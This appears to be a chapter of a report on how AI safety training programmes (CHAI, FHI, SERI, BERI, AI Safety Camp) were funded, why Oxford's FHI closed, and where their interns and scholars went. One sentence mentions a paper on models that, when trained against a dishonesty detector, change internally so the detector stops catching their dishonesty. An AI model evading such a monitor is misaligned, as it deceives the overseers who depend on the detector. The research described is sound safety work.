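The organisers scheduled this edition online for January to April 2026. There were 27 projects, and the organisers expected ten hours' work a week, according to Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's event listing, *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)*. Some of the projects were not research in the usual sense. AI Safety Camp announced that one team planned a YouTube channel of short videos about the danger of losing control of AI, with a first target of 1,000 subscribers. A count of publications would not include this team's results.

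## Funders, university rules and the closure of FHI

Open Philanthropy paid for much of what CHAI, FHI and SERI offered newcomers. But a centre inside a university also needs the university's permission to hire people and accept grants. FHI lost that permission in 2020, two years after receiving its largest donation, and closed in 2024.

### Where the money came from

The table shows the main grants for the three centres and their entry programmes. The figures come from the grant records of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy revised some amounts after the award date.

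| Date | Purpose | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Launch of CHAI, over five years | $5,555,550 | UC Berkeley |
| July 2017 | Support staff and engineers for CHAI | $403,890 | BERI |
| July 2018 | FHI's research and its scholars programme, over three years | $12,250,810 | FHI |
| February 2020 | Doctoral places at FHI | $939,263 | FHI |
| May 2020 | New research scholars at FHI | $1,586,224 | FHI |
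| January 2021 | Renewal for CHAI, over five years | $11,955,246 | UC Berkeley |
| January 2021 | SERI's work with students, over two years | $1,500,000 | SERI |
| May 2021 | Stipends for SERI's summer fellows | $210,000 | BERI |
| 2021 | FHI's early-career programmes, over two years | $3,121,861 | FHI, via Oxford |
| November 2021 | FHI's administration | $400,000 | FHI, via an outside charity |
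| After February 2022 | CHAI's interns, over two years | $500,000 | BERI |

CHAI would probably not have opened in 2016 without the first of these grants. Stuart Russell did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding. He had about $2.1 million from three other sources, but $1.5 million of that had to last ten years, and he had plans for most of the total. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for roughly $7–10 million. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, and knew of no other donor likely to give a large sum soon.

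The founding grant averages $1.1 million a year, less than the $1.5 million to $2 million that Russell thought CHAI could spend in its first year. The renewal averages about $2.4 million a year, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists student training as one of the grant's purposes.

The $500,000 for CHAI's interns, which covers stipends, software and computing, came too late for the cohorts of 2017 to 2021. If CHAI spent all of it on stipends at the later Berkeley rate, it could fund 14 to 18 interns a year, about twice the usual number. The money for the first thirty interns may have come from CHAI's general funds or through BERI, which received a further $705,000 over two years from Open Philanthropy for its work with CHAI.

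The 2018 award to FHI could have reached £13.4 million. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks*, the largest parts were for Owen Cotton-Barratt's training programme, biosecurity researchers and the institute's AI governance group. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called it the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history. The donors committed £6 million immediately, but much of the rest depended on FHI hiring people, so a hiring freeze could also cost the institute money that donors had already offered.

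In May 2020 Open Philanthropy added £1.3 million for future scholars, according to its *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme*. If this was for the eight or so people FHI planned to take in 2021, it came to about £81,000 a year each, which presumably included overheads as well as salary.

SERI's 2021 grant was six times the size of the one Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards had received in December 2019. According to Good Ventures, they planned to spend it on fellowships, research, career development, speakers and faculty support.

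The Long-Term Future Fund gave much smaller amounts in spring 2021: $60,000 to SERI, through BERI, and $48,000 to CHAI for research engineers. The fund made its own decisions, but its chair, Asya Bergal, also worked for Open Philanthropy. She warned readers not to take a grant from the fund as a sign that Open Philanthropy would also give.

### How BERI worked around university procedures

Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017. One of its first grants was $14,838 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which explained in *March 2017* (2017) that a nonprofit outside any university could help several organisations and act faster than a university could. Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's *BERI Grant Proposal 2017* (2017) describes roughly this procedure:

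1. A donor gives money to BERI for work with a university group.
2. A researcher in the group asks BERI for help with a particular task.
3. BERI's executive director considers how much the task matters and whether somebody else would do it anyway.
4. BERI hires a contractor, typically for a trial of about two months, and handles the contract and payroll.
5. The researcher uses the work without having to hire anyone through the university.

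In its first year, CHAI arranged a conference at short notice and outside normal working hours, when Berkeley's staff were not available to help, so BERI hired an event coordinator. BERI also took over CHAI's website from Smitha Milli, who was about to start a PhD there. BERI's web developer usually made changes on the day she asked for them, which left her more time for research. Both accounts come from a funding application, but Russell's administrator at Berkeley confirmed the first and Milli confirmed the second.

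University hiring procedures suit people who will stay for years, but they are slow and expensive for someone needed for two weeks. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* gives much the same reason for the 2017 grant, saying that universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative help. Academic careers add to the problem because a young researcher gets little credit for tidying up software or drawing diagrams, while a contractor who wants a job in industry can show such work to employers.

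BERI later bought equipment, software and food for university groups, and gave them an Uber account for travel, according to *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*. It was presumably also simpler for a nonprofit to pay stipends than for a university to put interns and fellows on its payroll. Some CHAI interns come from other universities and stay only a few months, and SERI's fellows in 2021 could live anywhere in the world.

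This flexibility added administrative costs. Of the $403,890 that BERI requested in 2017, $162,490 (40%) was for its own core staff and running costs over a year and a half. Those staff were also meant to help other groups, so not all of that money was for supporting CHAI. BERI planned to record how many requests it received and how satisfied researchers were, but to share the figures only with funders, so outsiders can't tell how much time it saved.

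Universities still seem to need this kind of help. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $70,000 to support more university groups in 2024. In May 2025 it recommended $380,800 to the University of Chicago and BERI for a student research fellowship, according to Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*. But BERI can only supply services, so it cannot admit a doctoral student or stop a university from closing a centre.

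### Whether the money steered students

In July 2023 the Washington Post published an article on elite schools and the "AI apocalypse", which the Anchorage Daily News also carried. It linked Stanford students' interest in AI catastrophes to recruitment by a movement with billionaire backers. The objection is that a single donor's priorities can spread through a campus. A student who might have studied surveillance or biased software may choose superintelligent AI instead because that field offers stipends.

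Open Philanthropy funded CHAI partly to influence careers, and it never hid this aim. Critics and supporters can therefore agree on what the aim was but disagree about whether a foundation should pursue it on a campus.

Early influence of this kind may last. Adam Gleave, the CHAI student who mentored many interns, was also a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund. In the fund's 2021 report, he called research directions "surprisingly sticky", because teams tend to hire people who have already done similar work. He was referring to students who might never move into AI safety, but the same would apply to an undergraduate whose first paid research was on AI safety.

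Gleave also wrote that effective altruism had influenced a large fraction of people in AI safety. He was grateful for the movement's support, but thought the field was failing to reach the much larger number of AI researchers outside it. He hoped more university labs would help by recruiting students who had heard little about AI safety.

Stanford's course on human extinction began before Open Philanthropy's first grant to Luby and Edwards, and the grants were for catastrophic risks in general. Accepting them did not commit Edwards to the donor's priorities, since he still worried more about climate change than AI in 2023. AI became more prominent at SERI after the first summer, but this could have had several causes.

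Other funders also influence what researchers study, sometimes more directly. In its early years FHI had to do research related to insurance because the reinsurance company Amlin paid part of its costs. FHI's later scholars had much more freedom, but a donor that pays only for work on existential risk still narrows students' choice of topic before they write a proposal.

By July 2022, BERI had received over $7 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and over $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Tallinn's money made BERI less dependent on Open Philanthropy, but he also supported work on existential risk, so students did not necessarily gain a wider choice of subjects.

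### The freeze at FHI

In 2020, FHI had plenty of money and had scheduled interviews for more scholars for 6 to 8 October. Late that year, its staff learned that they could no longer hire. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), reports that the hiring freeze covered new staff and new research scholars, and that fundraising was frozen too. Every former staff member he interviewed believed that the purpose was to throttle the institute. Ough writes that the university froze hiring, while FHI's closure statement attributes both freezes to the Faculty of Philosophy.

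The freeze may not have stopped everyone chosen that autumn from joining FHI. In spring 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund expected Michael Aird, a researcher it was helping to support, to spend half his time as a research scholar there. FHI told other applicants, without mentioning a freeze, that it expected to reopen applications in 2021 but that the timing was uncertain, partly because of the pandemic.

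In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.1 million over two years for the programmes, so it evidently still hoped they would continue. FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions to the freeze, but Anders Sandberg writes in his history of the institute that a large part of the 2018 donation remained unspent, first because the faculty had little capacity to handle hiring and then because of the freezes.

Spending money had been difficult even before then. According to a passage from Sandberg's history in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, it took 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. FHI staff jokingly invented a unit called "the Oxford" for the work of reading and writing that many emails.

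The university's procedures had more serious consequences for a COVID-19 forecasting project that Jan Kulveit had led during the first wave. He wanted to expand it to warn countries around the world about a possible second wave, and a donor offered to pay. But the plan involved hiring software engineers from outside Oxford, and the procedures made the grant too difficult to accept, so the expansion never happened. BERI did this kind of hiring for CHAI.

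### Departures and closure

FHI asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the university did not welcome this. Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. His letter praised Nick Bostrom's intellectual leadership, but said that he delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter later reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought it well-meaning, but said it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

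The AI governance group also left FHI in 2021. Its head, Allan Dafoe, had taken a senior job at DeepMind and could no longer lead a university centre, so the group became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Long-Term Future Fund's *July 2021* (2021) records a grant of $177,000 to set it up. The group might have left because of Dafoe's new job even without the freeze.

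With fewer people, FHI found it harder to manage its affairs. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support* reports that the $400,000 FHI received for administration in November 2021 came through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity outside the university. Tanya Singh, who ran much of the institute's administration, sometimes worked 22 hours a day. By the time she left in June 2022, FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator.

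In January 2023 Bostrom published a racist email he had written in 1996, along with an apology, after learning that a critic was about to release the email. The university suspended him while it investigated and forbade him to contact his colleagues. When his colleagues asked about FHI's future, the university would discuss it only with the director. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. He then returned to work.

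To save the institute, senior staff considered appointing a chief executive, attaching it to one of Oxford's colleges, moving it to the physics department or taking it out of the university. None of these plans worked out. Some staff suspected that the philosophy faculty had blocked the move to physics, but Ough reports no evidence that it did.

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 one of the researchers, Lewis Hammond, heard that the institute was closing when a university IT worker came to collect his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

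### Explanations for the closure

The university has said little in public. It told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and decided to close FHI "after such consideration". In a statement to the philosophy blog Daily Nous, included in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, it called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers. Bostrom says the university told him privately that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. According to Ough, Oxford has not contradicted him.

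FHI's members mostly blamed the faculty. Sandberg described "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", saying that rigid rules and slow decisions did not suit an institute that wanted to move quickly. Bostrom said that the faculty was used to replacing a teacher of ancient philosophy every 40 years, while FHI's research needs kept changing. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, said that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. Several people also said that relations worsened after a new faculty chair, who declined to be interviewed, arrived in 2018.

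Some people who had worked at FHI put more of the blame on the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a guest, so the faculty had to pay the monthly bills. These lapses were minor, but together they would have taken up the time of a small administrative team, and FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it.

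The hiring freeze began more than two years before Bostrom's email became public. It also came before the collapse in late 2022 of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, which damaged the reputation of effective altruism. Both events may have made FHI harder to rescue, but neither can explain why the faculty imposed the freeze.

The Global Priorities Institute, a similar centre in the same faculty, was still open when Ough published his account in November 2024. This suggests that the faculty did not object in principle to philanthropic money or to research on humanity's long-term future. But the institute was more conventionally academic, so the comparison can't show whether FHI's unusual research or its poor administration mattered more. Most of the detailed evidence comes from FHI's side, and the faculty has never publicly explained the freeze.

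### Losing a host and losing a grant

An independent workshop can depend on one donor as heavily as a university programme depends on its faculty's consent. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund described itself as AI Safety Camp's "most central and reliable funder", and that spring it gave the camp $85,000. The manager who reviewed the application was still worried about the lack of mentors, but he surveyed some former participants and found that several had benefited a great deal and none had noticed substantial harm. The camp could have lost its main source of support if his review had been less favourable.

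A workshop that loses a grant can stop paying stipends or move online, and the camp has survived years of low funding by running on a small budget. FHI could do little to adapt to the freeze, because it could not hire more scholars even though its donors were willing to pay for them.

University programmes also need donors, so they can fail by losing either their funding or their university's support. CHAI had some protection against both. Its main grants each covered five years, and its director was a senior computer scientist whose colleagues published at the same conferences as his students. SERI had less protection, because its main grant lasted two years and Edwards did not have tenure.

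A research group that loses its university's support can survive by moving out. The Centre for the Governance of AI left Oxford in 2021, and SERI's alignment scholars programme later became independent as well. FHI's senior staff also discussed leaving Oxford, but they were reluctant to give up a connection they valued.

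## Where the interns and scholars went

The centres often recorded what people did right after a programme but seldom what they did later. FHI published plans for eight of its first ten departing scholars. CHAI named its interns but rarely updated their profiles, and SERI's fellows are hard to trace.

### Three kinds of retention

Retention is the share of a group still doing relevant work at a stated later date. For these programmes it can mean any of the following:

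- **In the field:** the person still works on AI safety or another existential risk, for any employer.
- **In academia:** the person still studies or works at a university, on any subject.
- **At the host centre:** the person still has a job, a degree place or a formal affiliation at the centre that ran the programme.

A scholar who leaves FHI to teach ancient philosophy, for example, stays in academia but leaves the field.

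The results of a survey of former interns also depend on its date. Michelle Li, a CHAI intern in 2021, spent two years at Waymo, a self-driving car company, before she started a PhD at CHAI in autumn 2024. A 2023 survey would probably have counted her as having left academia, while a 2025 survey would have counted her as back at CHAI. Joar Skalse, who worked with CHAI's interns in 2021 as a collaborator, received his Oxford doctorate in 2025 and ran a start-up he had co-founded. He then returned to academia as a postdoc in technical AI safety, according to King's College London's *Joar Skalse*.

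### Allowing for people whose careers are unknown

Suppose a group has N people. S of them definitely stayed, and nobody knows what happened to another U. Retention is lowest if all the unknown people left and highest if they all stayed:

Lowest possible retention = S ÷ N

Highest possible retention = (S + U) ÷ N

The gap between the two is U ÷ N, so if outcomes are unknown for half the group, the gap is 50 percentage points regardless of how well the other half did.

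The people whose careers are unknown probably stayed in research at a lower rate than the others, so dividing S by the number of known careers would overstate the share who stayed. People who stayed are easier to find because universities and research organisations publish profiles of their staff, while someone who left to work at a bank has little reason to tell CHAI.

### The ten scholars who left FHI in 2020

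FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight of the ten scholars who left that autumn. The other two did not want to make theirs public yet.

| Scholar | Next step | Link to FHI | At a university | AI-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashwin Acharya | Research analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with a part-time master's | No | Yes | Yes |
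| Carina Prunkl | Postdoc at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cassidy Nelson | Acting co-lead of FHI's biotechnology team, while finishing a doctorate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chris van Merwijk | Researcher in FHI's AI safety team | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Max Daniel | Manager of the Research Scholars Programme | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Ondrej Bajgar | Oxford doctorate in autonomous intelligent machines, with an FHI affiliation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
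| Ozzie Gooen | Running the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute on a $200,000 grant | No | No | Unclear |
| Xavier Tierney | Master's in economics at the London School of Economics | No | Yes | No |
| Two others | Private | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Four of the ten scholars kept a role or affiliation at FHI, and the outcomes of two others are unknown, so between four and six (40% to 60%) stayed connected to the institute. One of the four, Bajgar, was only an affiliate, so the range is three to five if only jobs count.

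More of them stayed in academia, between seven and nine of the ten. Gooen was the only one of the eight without a university post or degree place. Acharya counts as staying in academia because CSET is part of Georgetown University, where he was also going to study.

The range for AI-related work is wider because two of the public plans are hard to classify. Daniel was going to manage a programme in which AI was one subject among several, and the other plan involved methods for handling uncertainty, which could be used on AI or almost anything else. If both cases count as unknown, S is still 4 but U rises to 4, so between 4 and 8 of the ten went into AI-related work. If neither counts as AI-related, the maximum is 6. "AI-related" is also a looser test than AI safety, since a doctorate on autonomous machines may have nothing to do with preventing serious harm.

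The percentages describe a group of ten leavers, not everyone who started together. Only nine scholars started in 2018, so at least one of the ten must have come from outside the first cohort. Perhaps someone from the second cohort left early, which FHI was usually happy to allow.

### What the FHI scholars did later

At least four of the eight stayed in work on AI or biosecurity. Acharya had spent a summer at CSET before his time as an Oxford scholar, according to CSET's *Ashwin Acharya*, and he returned there for his first job after FHI. By 2023 he was leading work on American AI regulation at Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, according to ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors*. AI Frontiers' *Ashwin Acharya* describes him as an AI policy researcher who has also worked with the think tank RAND, and lists an article of his from August 2025.

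Carina Prunkl moved from Oxford to an assistant professorship in the ethics of technology, according to Utrecht University's *Dr. Carina Prunkl*. Her later profile, *About me*, lists her as a researcher at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and a senior research fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. She was also lead writer of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI.

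Nelson finished her doctorate and became head of biosecurity policy at a British think tank, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Cassidy Nelson*, which gives no date. She therefore stayed in existential risk but left academia, and does not count as working on AI.

Bajgar was still publishing from Oxford in 2024. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) studied how a machine can work out an expert's goal by watching the expert act. The machine gives a probability to each possible goal, which is close to CHAI's idea that machines should be uncertain about what people want. Alessandro Abate, one of Bajgar's co-authors, also supervised Skalse's doctorate.

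The later careers of van Merwijk, Daniel, Gooen, Tierney and the two unnamed scholars are unconfirmed (U = 6). Between 4 and 10 of the ten therefore remain in the field, and between 2 and 8 remain in academia. The range for academia was 7 to 9 in 2020, so the estimate has become much less precise. None have been at FHI since it closed.

Some scholars outside this group also stayed in related work. According to the biography on his Effective Altruism Forum profile (finm), Fin Moorhouse was a research scholar at FHI, then an analyst at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and is now a research fellow at Forethought, a research nonprofit. The profile's headline is out of date and still lists his job at Longview.

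### CHAI's interns of 2017 and 2018

CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019) names nine interns but reports what only two of them did next. Beth Barnes had accepted a job at DeepMind, and Chris Cundy had started a PhD at Stanford.

Both stayed in AI safety. Barnes moved to OpenAI and later founded METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Cundy finished his PhD and joined FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that Adam Gleave founded. FAR.AI's page *Chris Cundy* lists a paper on what happens when developers train a model against a detector for dishonesty. One possible result is that the model's internal workings change so that the detector no longer catches its dishonesty.

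Alex Turner was a doctoral student at Oregon State University after his internship. He returned to CHAI as a research fellow in 2022 and then joined an alignment team at Google DeepMind. CHAI lists Matthew Rahtz as a research engineer at DeepMind, but does not say when he held the job or whether he worked on safety.

Steven Wang stayed at CHAI as a research engineer until 2021, then left for a master's degree at ETH Zurich, which he completed in 2023. What he did next is unknown. The current posts of Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, Jordan Alexander, Aaron David Tucker and James Drain are also unknown. Krasheninnikov worked at CHAI three times, and he and Alexander co-wrote a 2019 conference paper on inferring what people want from the state they have left the world in. The paper shows that they did publishable work with CHAI's researchers, but not whether they stayed.

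### The interns of 2020 and 2021

Two of the eight interns from summer 2020 have a confirmed later post. Johannes Treutlein completed his studies in Toronto and began a PhD at CHAI in autumn 2022. He studies whether AI systems keep the right goals in situations unlike their training. Stephen Casper was a PhD candidate at MIT in 2024, according to ERA Fellowship. His adviser there is Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who mentored another CHAI intern in summer 2020.

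For the other six, CHAI recorded only what they were doing around the time of the internship, which is not a destination.

The thirteen interns whom CHAI announced in 2021 are somewhat easier to trace. Five of them later had PhD places:

- Erik Jenner and Michelle Li at CHAI.
- Pavel Czempin at the University of Southern California. He also returned to CHAI for a second internship, on how an AI system can learn which of its human raters are experts.
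- Lauro Langosco at Cambridge, where he was working on AI safety in 2023.
- Matthew Farrugia-Roberts at Oxford, from 2024.

Farrugia-Roberts took three years to go from the internship to a doctorate, so a count one year after the internship would have missed the doctorate. In between, he worked for Timaeus, an AI safety nonprofit, and in a university AI safety lab at Cambridge, according to the University of Oxford's *Matthew Farrugia-Roberts*.

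Neel Nanda, also from the 2021 cohort, went on to lead interpretability research at Google DeepMind. The later careers of the other seven are unknown. Two of them had plans when they left. Joe Benton planned to start a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford, and Rafael Albert planned to spend time at the trading firm Jane Street before graduate study. It is unknown whether they did, so neither counts as traced.

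### The counts

The table puts each person in the category of their latest confirmed post. A doctoral student therefore counts under PhD places, and someone who finished a PhD and joined a nonprofit counts under nonprofits.

| Group | People | PhD place | Other research post in a university or public institute | AI company | Nonprofit | Government | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI scholars who left in autumn 2020 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
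| CHAI interns, 2017–18 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| CHAI interns, 2020 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| CHAI interns, 2021 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| SERI fellows, 2020 and 2021 | Unknown | – | – | – | – | – | All |

More searching would probably find many of the people listed as unknown. Of the confirmed posts, Langosco's dates from 2023, Casper's and Bajgar's date from 2024, and Nelson's and Rahtz's are undated. A strict count for 2025 or 2026 would move all five to the unknown column.

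Twelve of CHAI's thirty interns have a confirmed later post. Eleven of these posts involve AI safety or closely related research, and Rahtz's may or may not. The other 18 interns may also have stayed in the field, so retention there is between 37% (11 of 30) and 100%. Seven of the twelve confirmed posts are in academia, so retention in academia is between 23% (7 of 30) and 83% (25 of 30).

None of the thirty is known to have left the field, so the top of the first range is 100%. CHAI's own website and the websites of AI safety organisations are more likely to mention people who stayed than people who left, so this is not good evidence that nearly everyone stayed. Harry Giles had worked in finance before his internship in 2020, and Charlotte Roman's doctoral research was about how drivers respond to route-planning apps and traffic lights. Either could have returned to that kind of work without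 appearing in any of these sources.

The PhD places may also overstate how many former interns and scholars stay in academia long term. A doctorate often takes five years or more, so someone who started in 2022 or 2024 could easily still be a student in 2026. Whether they want an academic career will be clearer once they graduate.

No one in the table is known to work for a government, although some of those listed as unknown might. The column also leaves out people who advise governments from outside. Nelson has consulted for the World Health Organization, and Prunkl has worked with the British Ministry of Defence.

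### How many interns came back to CHAI

At least seven of the thirty interns worked or studied at CHAI again after their first internship:

- Treutlein, Jenner and Li as doctoral students.
- Wang as a research engineer.
- Turner as a research fellow.
- Krasheninnikov and Czempin for further short periods of research.

That is at least 23% of the interns, since CHAI may not have recorded every return visit. Fewer have stayed at CHAI, because Wang and Turner have left. CHAI lists three of the thirty interns (10%) as current doctoral students. This figure involves less guesswork than the others because CHAI knows who its own students are, though it may be slow to remove graduates from the list.

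### Why the mentors are easier to trace than the interns

Seven CHAI doctoral students mentored the summer 2020 interns, and CHAI lists a later job for each. Michael Dennis and Scott Emmons went to Google DeepMind, and Sam Toyer joined OpenAI's model safety team. Gleave founded FAR.AI, Daniel Filan became a research manager at MATS, and Lawrence Chan joined METR. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT.

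CHAI spent years with these people and kept their profiles up to date, but it generally left interns' profiles as they were at the time of the internship. Turner has two entries on the same page, one as a doctoral student in Oregon and one as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Treutlein, Jenner and Czempin also appear twice, at different stages of their careers. The later entries are there only because they returned to CHAI.

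At least six of the seven mentors work on AI safety, but only one has stayed in academia. If the interns now doing PhDs follow the same path, many of them will leave universities but keep working on AI safety.

### SERI's fellows

SERI's summer fellows of 2020 and 2021 are impossible to trace in the same way, because The Stanford Daily and Founders Pledge described the programme without naming the fellows.

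With nobody traced, S is 0 and U equals N, so retention could be anything from 0% to 100%. Even N is uncertain. Some fellows have probably mentioned the fellowship on a CV or personal website, but finding those few would not help much, because people who stayed in the field have more reason to mention it, and without a full list we could not tell how many others were missing.

SERI or Stanford may hold a list of everyone who received a stipend. Stanford could use it to publish totals, such as how many fellows were in doctoral programmes five years later, without naming anyone.

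### CHAI's list of successful alumni

In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) names four former or departing students who had done well: Dorsa Sadigh, a professor at Stanford; Jaime Fernández Fisac, a professor at Princeton; Hadfield-Menell, who was about to join MIT; and Rohin Shah, who was about to join DeepMind. All four were doctoral students, and none came from the internship.

Russell chose people for the list by how well they had done, so it does not give a retention rate. To qualify, a student had to have received significant training from CHAI or one of its lead researchers, have accepted an influential position, and seem likely to make a substantial contribution to alignment or the safety of society. To calculate a rate, CHAI would need to report how many students had received the same training, including those who left AI safety.

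CHAI's part in the four careers also varied. Sadigh did her PhD in another Berkeley lab from 2012 to 2017, mostly before CHAI opened in 2016, and came into contact with the centre by working with Anca Dragan. Shah started out in programming languages and switched to AI safety when he joined CHAI in 2017, so he is a better example of someone who entered the field through the centre.

The list gives some evidence of what people worked on. Russell counted 44 papers by Sadigh since July 2016, 33 of them directly related to CHAI's research goals. For Fisac it was 12 of 21. Both had therefore stayed in academia and kept working on related problems, although Russell decided which papers counted as related.

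CHAI's "alumni" include people who were never interns. When CHAI congratulated five new alumni on their next posts, they were a postdoc, two doctoral students and two research engineers, and only Wang, one of the engineers, had been an intern. When Founders Pledge praised CHAI's alumni, it probably meant the doctoral students on Russell's list, because it named the same four employers.

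## Whether university affiliation made the difference

At least 11 of CHAI's 30 interns and four of the ten scholars who left FHI in 2020 stayed in the field. A university could have helped keep them there by getting them into a PhD, giving them a credential that outsiders recognise, supervising them for longer, or making AI safety a respectable subject. But many might have stayed anyway, and some attended several programmes, so more than one organisation can claim credit for the same person's career.

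### Papers and references for PhD applications

An intern who applies for a PhD with a published paper and a reference from a known researcher has an advantage. If this advantage kept people in the field, interns with papers should have found PhD places more often than those without. In CHAI's 2020 cohort, two of the five interns with a paper, Johannes Treutlein and Stephen Casper, have confirmed PhD places. None of the three without a listed paper has a confirmed later post. This is consistent with the explanation, but it covers only eight interns, and published researchers are easier to trace.

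Russell reports that the admissions committee of Berkeley's AI lab, which included several CHAI professors, saw more and more applicants mention CHAI in their statements. A record six new PhD students joined the centre in autumn 2020. CHAI evidently attracted students to Berkeley, but most of the applicants who mentioned it had presumably never been interns there. Former interns had a further advantage at Berkeley, because committee members could ask their colleagues about them. This may have helped Treutlein, Erik Jenner and Michelle Li return as doctoral students.

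### A credential that outsiders recognise

A university's name should help most when the person reading a CV has never heard of the programme. In 2020 a commenter on *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, who worked with several of the scholars, predicted that the position would be a prestigious step towards policy or academic jobs outside effective altruism. One of the scholars listed university affiliation, funding and flexibility among the things that left them free to pursue the best opportunities they found.

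If the commenter was right, former scholars should have gone on to work in governments and ordinary university departments. Carina Prunkl's posts at Utrecht and Inria fit that prediction. But none of the former scholars or interns has a confirmed government job, and many went to employers or supervisors who already knew the field well.

A university's name seems to matter less inside the field. MATS, SERI's former alignment programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Employers relied most on having worked with a candidate themselves or on a reference from a researcher they trusted, and found both more informative than credentials or publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since professors tend to call all their students brilliant. A reference from a CHAI mentor would probably satisfy these employers, but so would one from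 a respected researcher at a nonprofit.

### More time with a supervisor

A typical AI Safety Camp participant put in about a hundred hours. A CHAI intern who worked full-time for three months put in nearly five hundred, and FHI's scholar programme lasted two years. If time with a supervisor keeps people in the field, longer programmes should have higher retention whoever runs them.

Some employers told MATS that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. A mentor who has known someone for longer can therefore write a more useful reference. But FHI's scholars, who stayed longest, were the ones who complained about a lack of senior guidance, so a long post does not guarantee much supervision.

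A nonprofit with enough money can also employ someone for two years, but it cannot award a doctorate, which usually brings several years with the same supervisor. The advantage of a university is therefore clearest for interns who go on to a PhD.

### Respectability for the subject

CHAI's 2020 report lists "legitimacy building" among the centre's goals. By being open about its concern with AI risk, CHAI hoped to make it easier for other researchers to take up the subject, publish papers and apply for grants. It sent most of its papers to selective mainstream conferences, and Russell believed that this had helped make AI safety a respectable field. As far as CHAI knew, Dylan Hadfield-Menell was the first person to get a faculty job at a major university with a job talk about the risks of misaligned AI.

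Just over half of the participants in CHAI's 2020 workshop told the organisers that they had made significant changes to their work because of it. Most participants already had a strong interest in the subject.

Respectability would also help people who had nothing to do with CHAI. A former AI Safety Camp participant has a better chance of publishing a paper if reviewers take the subject seriously. Retention could then rise at every programme, and a comparison between CHAI's interns and the camp's participants would not show the effect. A comparison over time might show it, but funding grew over the same years and ChatGPT made the subject famous, which could also explain a rise in retention.

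### Selection, commitment and money

FHI accepted 4 to 6% of applicants to its scholars programme, while AI Safety Camp accepted about 80% in 2018. This difference in selectivity alone could have given FHI higher retention than the camp.

Independent programmes can be just as selective. MATS had roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers, a rate of about 5%. High retention among MATS alumni would show that a programme can do well without a university, but not whether the training or the selection was responsible.

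Many participants had probably chosen the field before they applied, since several at FHI and CHAI were already active in effective altruism. MATS asked the 63 scholars in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done otherwise. Of these, 24% said they might have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21% might have taken a job at a technology company outside alignment. Scholars could give several answers, so these groups may overlap. Those who would have done independent research might well have stayed in the field without MATS, although it would have been harder without a mentor or a stipend.

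Longer funding also raises retention while the money lasts, since a two-year salary almost automatically keeps a scholar in the field for two years. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, told her personal grants had settled his doubts about whether a career in AI safety was financially responsible.

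Whether participants stay in the field after their funding ends depends on how many jobs there are. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025, compared with about $9 million from all donors in 2017. An intern who left CHAI in 2017 had far fewer jobs to apply for than someone who left MATS in 2025, so the same retention rate would be more impressive for CHAI.

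### People who attended several programmes

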